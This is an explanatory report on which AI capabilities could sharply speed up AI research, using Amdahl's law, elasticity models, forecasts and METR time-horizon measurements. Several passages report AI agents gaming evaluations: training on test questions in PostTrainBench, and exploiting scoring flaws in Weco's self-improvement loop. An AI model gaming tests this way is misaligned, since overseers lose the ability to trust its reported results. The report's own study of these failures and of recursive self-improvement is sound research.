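# Which AI capabilities would sharply speed up AI progress, and how to detect them early

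## What a bottleneck capability is

AI research means finding ideas, writing code, gathering data, running experiments, and training and evaluating models to make better AI systems. Until recently people did nearly all of it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's Claude models now write more than 80 per cent of the code that staff merge into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. People still choose most of the goals and decide which results to trust.

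A bottleneck capability is an ability whose absence or weakness in AI systems is the main limit on the speed of AI research. Researchers disagree about which ability that is. Some point to automated coding and experiments, which have already advanced a long way. Others point to independent work on long projects, research judgement, learning from little feedback, cheaper inference (running a trained model, as opposed to training it), or robots that could automate chip production. Still others think no single ability is decisive. The answer affects where an observer should look for an acceleration. If coding is the limit, the acceleration should already be visible inside AI companies, but if chips are the limit, the observer should watch the factories that make them.

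### How a new model is made

Suppose a researcher has an idea for a cheaper way for a language model to keep track of a long conversation. An engineer turns the idea into code and fixes the bugs. The team then trains small models with and without the change and compares them, which costs a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a full-sized model. If the change helps, the team includes it with many others in a large training run. Such a run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Staff then evaluate the finished model, and what they learn shapes the next round of ideas.

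Two kinds of employee carry out these steps. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the usual tasks of each. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, keep it from crashing, look for efficiency gains, and build datasets and simulated environments. In practice the two jobs overlap. A company also has to raise money, hire people and keep its machines running.

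All this work draws on six inputs, three of which are kinds of computing power ("compute").

| Input | What it is | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour | Scientists, engineers and managers | Every stage, above all the choice of ideas and the judging of results |
| AI labour | Models that carry out research tasks | Mostly coding, running experiments and checking code |
| Inference compute | Computing power that runs trained models | Wherever AI labour does; it sets how much AI labour a company has |
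| Experiment compute | Computing power for trying out ideas | Small experiments and trial runs |
| Training compute | Computing power for the final training run | The large training run |
| Data | Text, human demonstrations, practice tasks with checkable answers | All training, small and large |

Experiments use far more computing power than final training runs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its 2024 research compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final runs. They found no data on the share of research budgets that goes to inference.

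In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought traces AI progress to two sources. The first is more computing power and data. OpenAI's GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could write working code and translate between languages, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. The second is better software, which includes everything except the hardware, from a model's architecture to the tools around it. Researchers often measure software by its algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

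### Why one faster step is not enough

If coding takes up half of a 100-day research project, a tool that makes coding ten times faster would cut the project to 55 days, with 5 for coding and 50 for everything else. The project would go about 1.8 times faster. Even instantaneous coding would only double the project's speed, because the other work would still take 50 days.

In general, if a step takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

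1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

By the same arithmetic, speeding up coding makes progress on the rest of the work more valuable. Before the coding tool arrives, doubling the speed of the other half of the work saves 25 days out of 100, which makes the project 1.3 times as fast. Afterwards it saves the same 25 days out of only 55, which makes the project 1.8 times as fast. An ability that seemed to matter little when people typed all the code can therefore become the bottleneck capability once they no longer do.

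As Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human code review became the new bottleneck, and employees came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue. The company responded by automating part of the review. A test on past code changes found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

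Amdahl's law assumes that a team keeps doing the same work in the same proportions. In practice, when one input becomes easier to get, people use more of it and try to get by with less of whatever is still scarce. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, so nobody would have done it without Claude.

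How far they can do so depends on whether the inputs are complements or substitutes. Inputs are complements when a shortage of one limits how much adding more of the other helps, and substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other. Suppose a company suddenly has a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips. If those researchers can learn as much from a few well-designed small experiments as their predecessors did from many large ones, labour substitutes for experiment compute and research speeds up. If every idea needs a test near full scale, the two are complements, and most of the new researchers have to wait for chips.

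Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. In the 100-day project, the elasticity of overall speed to coding speed begins at 0.5 and falls to about 0.09 once coding is ten times faster. Both figures equal the share of the project's time that coding takes at that point. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently and returns are proportional to scale, the elasticity of its research effort to each input equals that input's share of the spending. This is one reason they ask AI companies to publish how they divide their budgets among staff, experiments and inference.

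### Machines that design machines

The idea that AI might speed up its own development is much older than any system able to do so. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), quotes this passage at the start and credits the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to a 2001 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Cunningham and colleagues say only that Yudkowsky popularised the term and plausibly coined it.

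Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post of 1 December 2008. According to the wiki summary accompanying a later repost, he argues that a process good at developing other processes should either flatline or take off almost at once when applied to itself, and that progress at a human pace is the least likely result.

Good started with a machine that already surpassed its designers and left open how anyone would get there. Tom Davidson modelled that path while at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), measures the time from when AI could readily do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, to when it could readily do 100 per cent. "Readily" means profitably, after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. Davidson's best guess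 was that reaching 100 per cent would take 10,000 times as much effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) as reaching 20 per cent. But AI systems between those two points would already be helping with research, which would shorten the time needed to reach 100 per cent.

Davidson put the chance of going from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them in less than a year at about 15 per cent, and in less than five years at about 60 per cent. The transition might be slow if AI does the first fifth by using unusual strengths, such as memory and vast experience, that help little with the rest. The argument for a fast transition was that a system able to do 90 per cent of cognitive tasks would speed up work on automating the last 10 per cent and attract more investment. Much of the debate about bottleneck capabilities is still about how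 hard those last tasks are.

### Three meanings of "speed-up"

People who say that AI will speed up AI research may have any of three things in mind.

The most modest kind is a one-off speed-up, in which research moves to a faster pace and stays there. The 1.8 in the worked example is one, and so is uplift, which is how many times more a researcher or team gets done with AI than without it. A laboratory with a constant uplift of two makes two years' progress every year, but its progress does not keep accelerating.

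A self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim. Cunningham and colleagues define it as occurring when AI systems are enough to make progress in AI capabilities accelerate without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. Progress that speeds up because a company has hired more people and bought more chips does not qualify, which excludes much of recent history. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

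In the strict sense that Cunningham and colleagues use, an "intelligence explosion" means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, and treats the infinity as a sign that the equations stop matching reality before then. Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential curve without reaching infinity. Capabilities can reach infinity in finite time only if the time between generations of AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation takes a fixed three months to train, that cannot happen, however large the improvements.

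Chan and colleagues use the practical sense, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. When better software alone causes this, they call it a software-driven intelligence explosion. Such an explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration, but that isn't sufficient, because the acceleration can be too gradual or end too soon.

Good's "unquestionably" passes over these distinctions. Full automation of research does not by itself produce a self-sustaining acceleration, and a short calculation shows why. Write A for algorithmic efficiency. A higher A affects the rate of new improvements in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, usually for the worse, because researchers find the easy ones first. It also makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems do more research. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on a 1995 model of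 innovation by the economist Charles Jones, add the two effects together. Progress in A accelerates by itself only if

(elasticity of new improvements to A) + (elasticity of new improvements to AI capability × elasticity of AI capability to A) > 1.

A grows at a steady percentage rate if the total is exactly one, and its growth gradually slows if the total is below one. The share of research that AI does is not a separate term.

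Chan and colleagues work through a case in which AI does all the research and the AI workforce grows in proportion to A. The total elasticity is then (1 − β) + λ, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ measures how much extra researchers add. If β = 0.8 and λ = 0.6, the total is 0.8, and each doubling of A takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before, even though research is fully automated. If the two values are swapped, the total is 1.2, and each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time. Doublings get faster only if the ratio λ/β is above one. This ratio, known as the returns to research effort, or r, is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Published estimates of r mostly lie above one, with wide margins of error.

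A fully automated laboratory with r below one might still make rapid progress when its AI workforce first takes over, then slow down. Toner and colleagues call a closely related outcome a "fizzle", in which automation keeps spreading through the research process but capabilities level off fairly early.

Acceleration can also begin before automation is complete, and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI greatly improves one component of a system while the others stay the same. For example, code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its potential can at best become twice as fast. After that, the components that AI has not improved limit overall progress. Amdahl's law therefore applies to the finished model as well as to the researcher's working day.

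### What to ask of each candidate

The arithmetic suggests three questions to put to any proposed bottleneck capability.

How much a capability would speed up AI progress depends on how much of the time and money in AI research goes to the work it would do, and on whether more of that work can substitute for something scarcer. A capability that makes every stage slightly faster may speed up progress more than one that takes over a single stage entirely.

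If AI gained a bottleneck capability, something else would then limit progress. Chan and colleagues list the main possibilities: diminishing returns, shortages of compute or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. A capability is a strong candidate if the next limit is far off, because a close one would allow little more than a one-off speed-up.

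Without measurements, arguments about bottleneck capabilities tend to go in circles because each side can explain away the other's evidence. Toner and colleagues found this at their workshop. When the AI models of the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, some took it as a sign of limited general intelligence. Others blamed a gap in the software tools, which they expected to close soon and allow rapid progress.

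Two measures of general progress come up repeatedly. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale of model capability.

Cunningham and colleagues use the index to express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in terms a company could check. They roughly estimate that each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores sixteen points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came over those sixteen points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold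 figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain per point even smaller, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

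## The case for automated coding and experiments

Most of the steps between a research idea and a finished model are software work, and the result of an experiment is usually a number. People who see coding and experiments as the bottleneck argue that an AI that could do both would start a feedback loop. Better AI would run more experiments, the experiments would yield better methods, and developers could use those methods in the next model almost at once. A better chip design, by contrast, takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

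Anthropic argues from the field's history that an AI able to code and run experiments would speed up progress considerably, even if it never learned to choose good research directions. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's leading language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, so progress depends largely on how many experiments they can run and how soon they get the results. With such an AI, each person could direct far more work.

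Coding is also easier to teach than other research skills. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divide AI research into experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results) and experiment implementation (writing, running and monitoring the code). They expect AI to master implementation first. Developers have plenty of code to train models on, and it is easier to judge whether a program works than whether a research direction is promising.

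Later evidence supports them on the value of easy checking. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on the task suite of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. On randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies, however, they are only half to a third as long as on METR's suite. Time horizons are therefore about 40 to 60 times longer on the most easily checked software tasks than on a company's ordinary work. How far automated coding can speed up research depends partly on how much of that ordinary work people can turn into tasks with automatic checks.

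### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast accompanies AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. The forecast has four milestones. The speed-ups in the table are for software progress alone, with training compute held constant. A speed-up of five means that a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would in five weeks without AI.

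| Milestone | Meaning | Speed-up of software progress | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply | 5 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the best human AI researcher's whole job, faster and cheaply | 25 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best human at AI research | 250 | November 2027 |
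| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | December 2027 |

The company reaches the first milestone when it can use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 coding agents for every human researcher it employs, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's top coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster.

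They expect only a fivefold gain in research because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. But if coding takes half of a project's time, Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding it up to at most twofold. The rest has to come from using automated coding to get more out of scarce computing power.

Most of the estimated speedup comes from a change in how a company allocates its chips. At present, one team's experiments run while another team writes code. Once coding takes almost no time, the company can give all its chips to the most promising project for a while, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They add a factor of 1.2 to 2 for replacing large experiments with smaller ones, another factor of 1.2 to 2 for catching bugs before experiments run and stopping hopeless runs early, and a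 factor of 1.1 to 1.5 for more elaborate experiments. They then deduct a little because identical AI coders would share blind spots. The product is about 5.8, which they lower to 5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that all of these factors are guesses. The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they rejected as too high, and they admit that this counts against their estimate for the coder too. They based their figure of 25 for the researcher mainly on surveys instead. One line of reasoning begins with staff who work 30 times faster but have no extra chips, and so have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. From informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that such a cut would slow research to 22 per cent of its normal rate, which reduces the speed-up from 30 to about 7. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and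 by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then subtract something for lack of diversity to get 26. The evidence is thin, because the factor of 2.5 rests on answers from eight acquaintances at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Coding matters so much in this forecast because automating it shortens the wait for the next milestone, a superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland put a 15 per cent chance on the first superhuman coder already being one. If it isn't, they think people working without AI would need about four years to close the gap. In their simulation, the gap closes in about four months, because the coder helps with the work and each improvement speeds up the next.

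Their dates have since moved both later and earlier. In December 2025, the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from their organisation, the AI Futures Project, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their old model had. This was in large part because they now expected smaller speed-ups before full automation. They also adopted a simpler milestone, the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

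In August 2026 the AI Futures Project explained how a date for the Automated Coder follows from a few assumptions. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast, that the Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20 times, and that the gain (the speedup minus one) was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes the gain a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time closer to three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. The group estimated that events were then moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario.

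Three months later, after METR assessed the pace of progress inside Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Progress reached that level five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. All of the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their definition is looser than the one they used in 2025. It roughly requires that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI.

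In August, the chance of an acceleration this large by November was below 4 per cent under even the most aggressive version of their own model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks growth in experiment compute is a likely cause of the recent acceleration. To the extent that this is right, the acceleration is weaker evidence for the power of automated coding.

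### How much of the coding AI already does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on coding inside an AI company. As Claude's share of merged code rose past 80 per cent, output per person also rose. The amount of code each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 once Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models began to work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level.

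Code quality seems to have held up. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another Claude model judged the results.

The company also tests how well its models run experiments. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The case for automated experiments rests on tasks like this one, which have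 a fixed goal and a score that arrives quickly, though a person still had to choose the goal.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Even if every line were as useful as before, research would not go eight times as fast, because researchers do more than code. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure implies, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

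Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that people divide their time sensibly. The outcome then depends on how well code substitutes for other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero for perfect complements, which are useful only in fixed proportions, and high for near substitutes. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, the researcher's uplift U is

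U = (½ × g^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1)).

Anthropic has not published g. The eightfold rise in output reflects both faster coding and any change in the time people spend coding, so each value of σ implies a different g.

| Substitutability (σ) | Coding speed-up per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
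| 2.0 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code and other work are strong complements (σ = 0.5), researchers soon have all the code they can use and shift their time to whatever else is slowing them down. They code for about a third as long as before, so each hour must produce 23 times as much code for the total to rise eightfold. Their uplift is 2.75. If code and other work are near substitutes (σ = 3), researchers spend nearly all their time coding because it has become so productive. Their coding time almost doubles, so the same eightfold rise requires only 4.2 times as much code per hour, and their uplift is 3.07.

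The uplift is therefore close to 2.8 in either case. Kwa notes that this is partly a coincidence, because σ barely affects the estimate when output rises by a factor near 7.4. The figures also make extreme complementarity unlikely. With fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law, researchers could use at most twice as much code, however fast they could produce it. So either Anthropic's researchers have found ways to substitute code for other work, or much of the new code is worth little.

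The cases match for the present but diverge sharply if AI makes coding another ten times faster. By Kwa's formula, uplift would rise to only about 3.5 if code and other work are strong complements, and it could never pass 4 however fast coding became. Uplift would reach about 9 at σ = 1, and about 30 if they are near substitutes. Automated coding could therefore transform research if they are near substitutes, but most of its benefit has already arrived if they are strong complements. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how much of their time its researchers now spend coding. A share near 17 per cent would point to strong complements, and one near 95 per cent to substitutes.

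Kwa gives several reasons the true uplift could be lower. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long for the same work, which is near the middle of that range, useful output has risen 4.4 times and uplift is about 2. Researchers may also be writing code that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies between tasks in a project and completely reworking a project's statistics for one check. Some people may also write more code just because it has become fun. AI probably speeds up routine code more than code in which mistakes are costly, and adjusting for that alone lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone, and thinks help with other tasks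 could push the total higher.

AI progress speeds up less than researchers do, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the pace of progress is proportional to the speed of labour raised to the power 0.55. By this rule, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This could explain why Anthropic reported in April 2026 that AI was still "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. The company added that the gains were mostly in engineering and not in research judgement.

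### What happened when METR timed developers

Comparing the same kind of work with and without AI would measure uplift more directly. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent (METR, 2026), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. This is a good reason to discount surveys in which staff estimate their own uplift, including the one in which Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain.

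The result is weak evidence about current tools, which are far more capable, so METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part before, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 per cent less time, and the interval again included zero.

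METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers stayed out of the study because they did not want to work without AI, a problem that grows as AI becomes more useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, which are the tasks where the largest gains would have appeared. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any single task had taken.

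Fast work also helps little if it has to be redone. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half. The fixes came from models of 2024 and 2025, so the rejection rate may well be lower today, but an AI trained to satisfy tests can still fall short of what a project needs. Automated research could have the same problem if companies judge it by scores alone.

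### Tests on whole research tasks

Some researchers have tested AI on complete research tasks, from a goal to a measured result. An early example is *RE-Bench* by Wijk, Lin, Becker and colleagues at METR (2024), which gave AI agents and human experts seven open-ended machine-learning problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The AI systems of the time quickly found easy gains but made poor use of extra time.

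*PostTrainBench*, by Rank, Bhatnagar, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), comes closer to the work of building a model. An agent gets ten hours and one high-end chip to make a small language model that has had only its basic training as good as it can at a given benchmark. In the first published results, the best agent's models averaged 23 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the versions the original developers had tuned. On one narrow skill, calling software tools correctly, an agent's model scored 89 per cent and the developers' version 67 per cent. Agents sometimes cheated, for example by training the model on the test questions.

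In 2026 the company Weco used an AI agent to improve the code of a research agent. According to the website Noqta, the inner agent worked on machine-learning tasks while the outer agent proposed changes to the inner agent's code, including its prompts and the way it searched for solutions. The outer agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, kept a change only if the new version beat the best one so far. The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, so that Weco could afford more attempts. In 100 steps over eight days, the outer agent found seven successively better versions.

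The system rejected about 90 per cent of the proposed changes, according to a guide from iCompaas. The improved agent scored 0.053 higher on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of machine-learning competition problems, a difference that chance would rarely produce. It exploited flaws in the scoring 34 per cent of the time, down from 63 per cent, while an agent that people had tuned by hand did so 42 per cent of the time. Part of each test was hidden from the agents, and every evaluation had a fixed budget, so the gains did not come simply from spending more.

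The loop worked partly because an automatic, easily computed score distinguished better agents from worse ones. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that agents that edit their own code usually slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can measure. Researchers at Cambridge, NVIDIA and Flower Labs have developed a method meant to keep agents improving past this point.

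For progress to accelerate by itself, the improved agent would also have to be better at making improvements. Weco's published gains are in the inner agent's work on machine-learning problems, and they don't show whether the seventh version could have found an eighth sooner than the original would have. A direct test would put the improved agent in the outer role with the same budget and count how many useful changes it finds.

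## The case for independent work on long projects

Weco's agent could check an automatic score after every change it made. A research project at an AI company rarely has such a score, and it can last for weeks or months. Someone testing a new training method has to remember why the team dropped the first version, notice that last week's result no longer makes sense, and change the plan without forgetting its purpose. On one view of the bottleneck, AI systems still cannot do this. They can write the code, start the runs, read the logs and draft the report, but over several weeks they lose track of what they have done and why, so a person has to keep stepping in.

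*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) observes that AI agents often seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills and knowledge needed for single steps. METR had this weakness in mind when it began measuring time horizons. The early RE-Bench results fitted the paper's description, since agents lost their lead over human experts as the time limit grew.

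If this is the main limit, removing it would let one researcher direct many projects at once, even if no single step became faster. OpenAI plans its research in similar terms. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

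### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from a paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) with the same title as METR's post. They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing financial trades takes eight hours. A program scores every task.

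Skilled people then do the tasks while being timed. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average that keeps one very slow person from dominating the result.

Next, METR gives the same tasks to an AI model, together with software that lets it run commands and see what happens. METR now runs each model six times on every task and checks the runs for cheating. It then fits a curve to the results:

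chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A model that completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and few of the 16-hour ones has a horizon of about two hours.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can keep running. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already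 failed.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

| Published | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
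| April 2025 | o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new tasks | up to 27 hours |

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Growth then sped up, and METR had trouble finding tasks hard enough to measure it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task collection to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger collection.

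*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced harder tasks that still have checkable answers. The best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours on these tasks, about three and a half working days, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on the January update, said growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Its argument was that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable results, and could not keep up that pace once it took a sizeable share of their computing power. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

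### When a month of work might come within reach

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the current horizon. Reaching it would take 2.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months at 3.6 months per doubling. On this trend, AI would complete half of month-long tasks by September 2027.

Chan and colleagues extrapolate from METR's older task collection, on which horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024, and conclude that AI could complete tasks of several months by mid-2028. This date looks later mainly because the tasks are longer. If the 3.6-month trend continued to mid-2028, the horizon would be a little over 1,000 hours, or about six working months, so the two estimates roughly agree.

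Both are tentative forecasts, because they assume that growth continues at its recent pace on tasks far longer than any METR has used. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the month-long horizon would arrive around mid-2028 instead of September 2027. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the slower trend of the time and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031.

Even people close to the measurements have guessed both too low and too high. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, predicted in early 2026 that horizons on software tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The horizon measured in November was only 27 hours, but the new tasks may be harder than the ones the author had in mind.

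### Why half the time is not enough

A researcher who hands a month's work to a model will want it to succeed more than half the time. How much shorter a task must be for the model to complete it reliably depends on how the risk of failure builds up as the work goes on.

The simplest assumption is that the risk of failure is the same in every hour of a task. The chance of success on a task of t hours is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the horizon in hours. With a 27-hour horizon, the chance of success halves with every additional 27 hours, which is a 2.5 per cent risk of failure per hour. The model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine hours, 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes, and 1.4 per cent of the time on tasks of a month.

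Measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant risk of failure would imply. GPT-5's should have been about 44 minutes, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figure as 25 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, rather than the roughly one third expected under constant risk. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of a little over five hours.

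Toby Ord, who first proposed the constant-risk model, has since given it up. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a number k to describe how the risk changes. The risk is constant if k is one and falls as the task goes on if k is lower. Hamilton's estimates cluster around 0.6 for AI agents and are about 0.37 for people. The table applies three curves to a 27-hour horizon.

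| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of completing a 167-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (k = 1) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 1.4% |
| Falling risk (k = 0.6) | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds | 13% |
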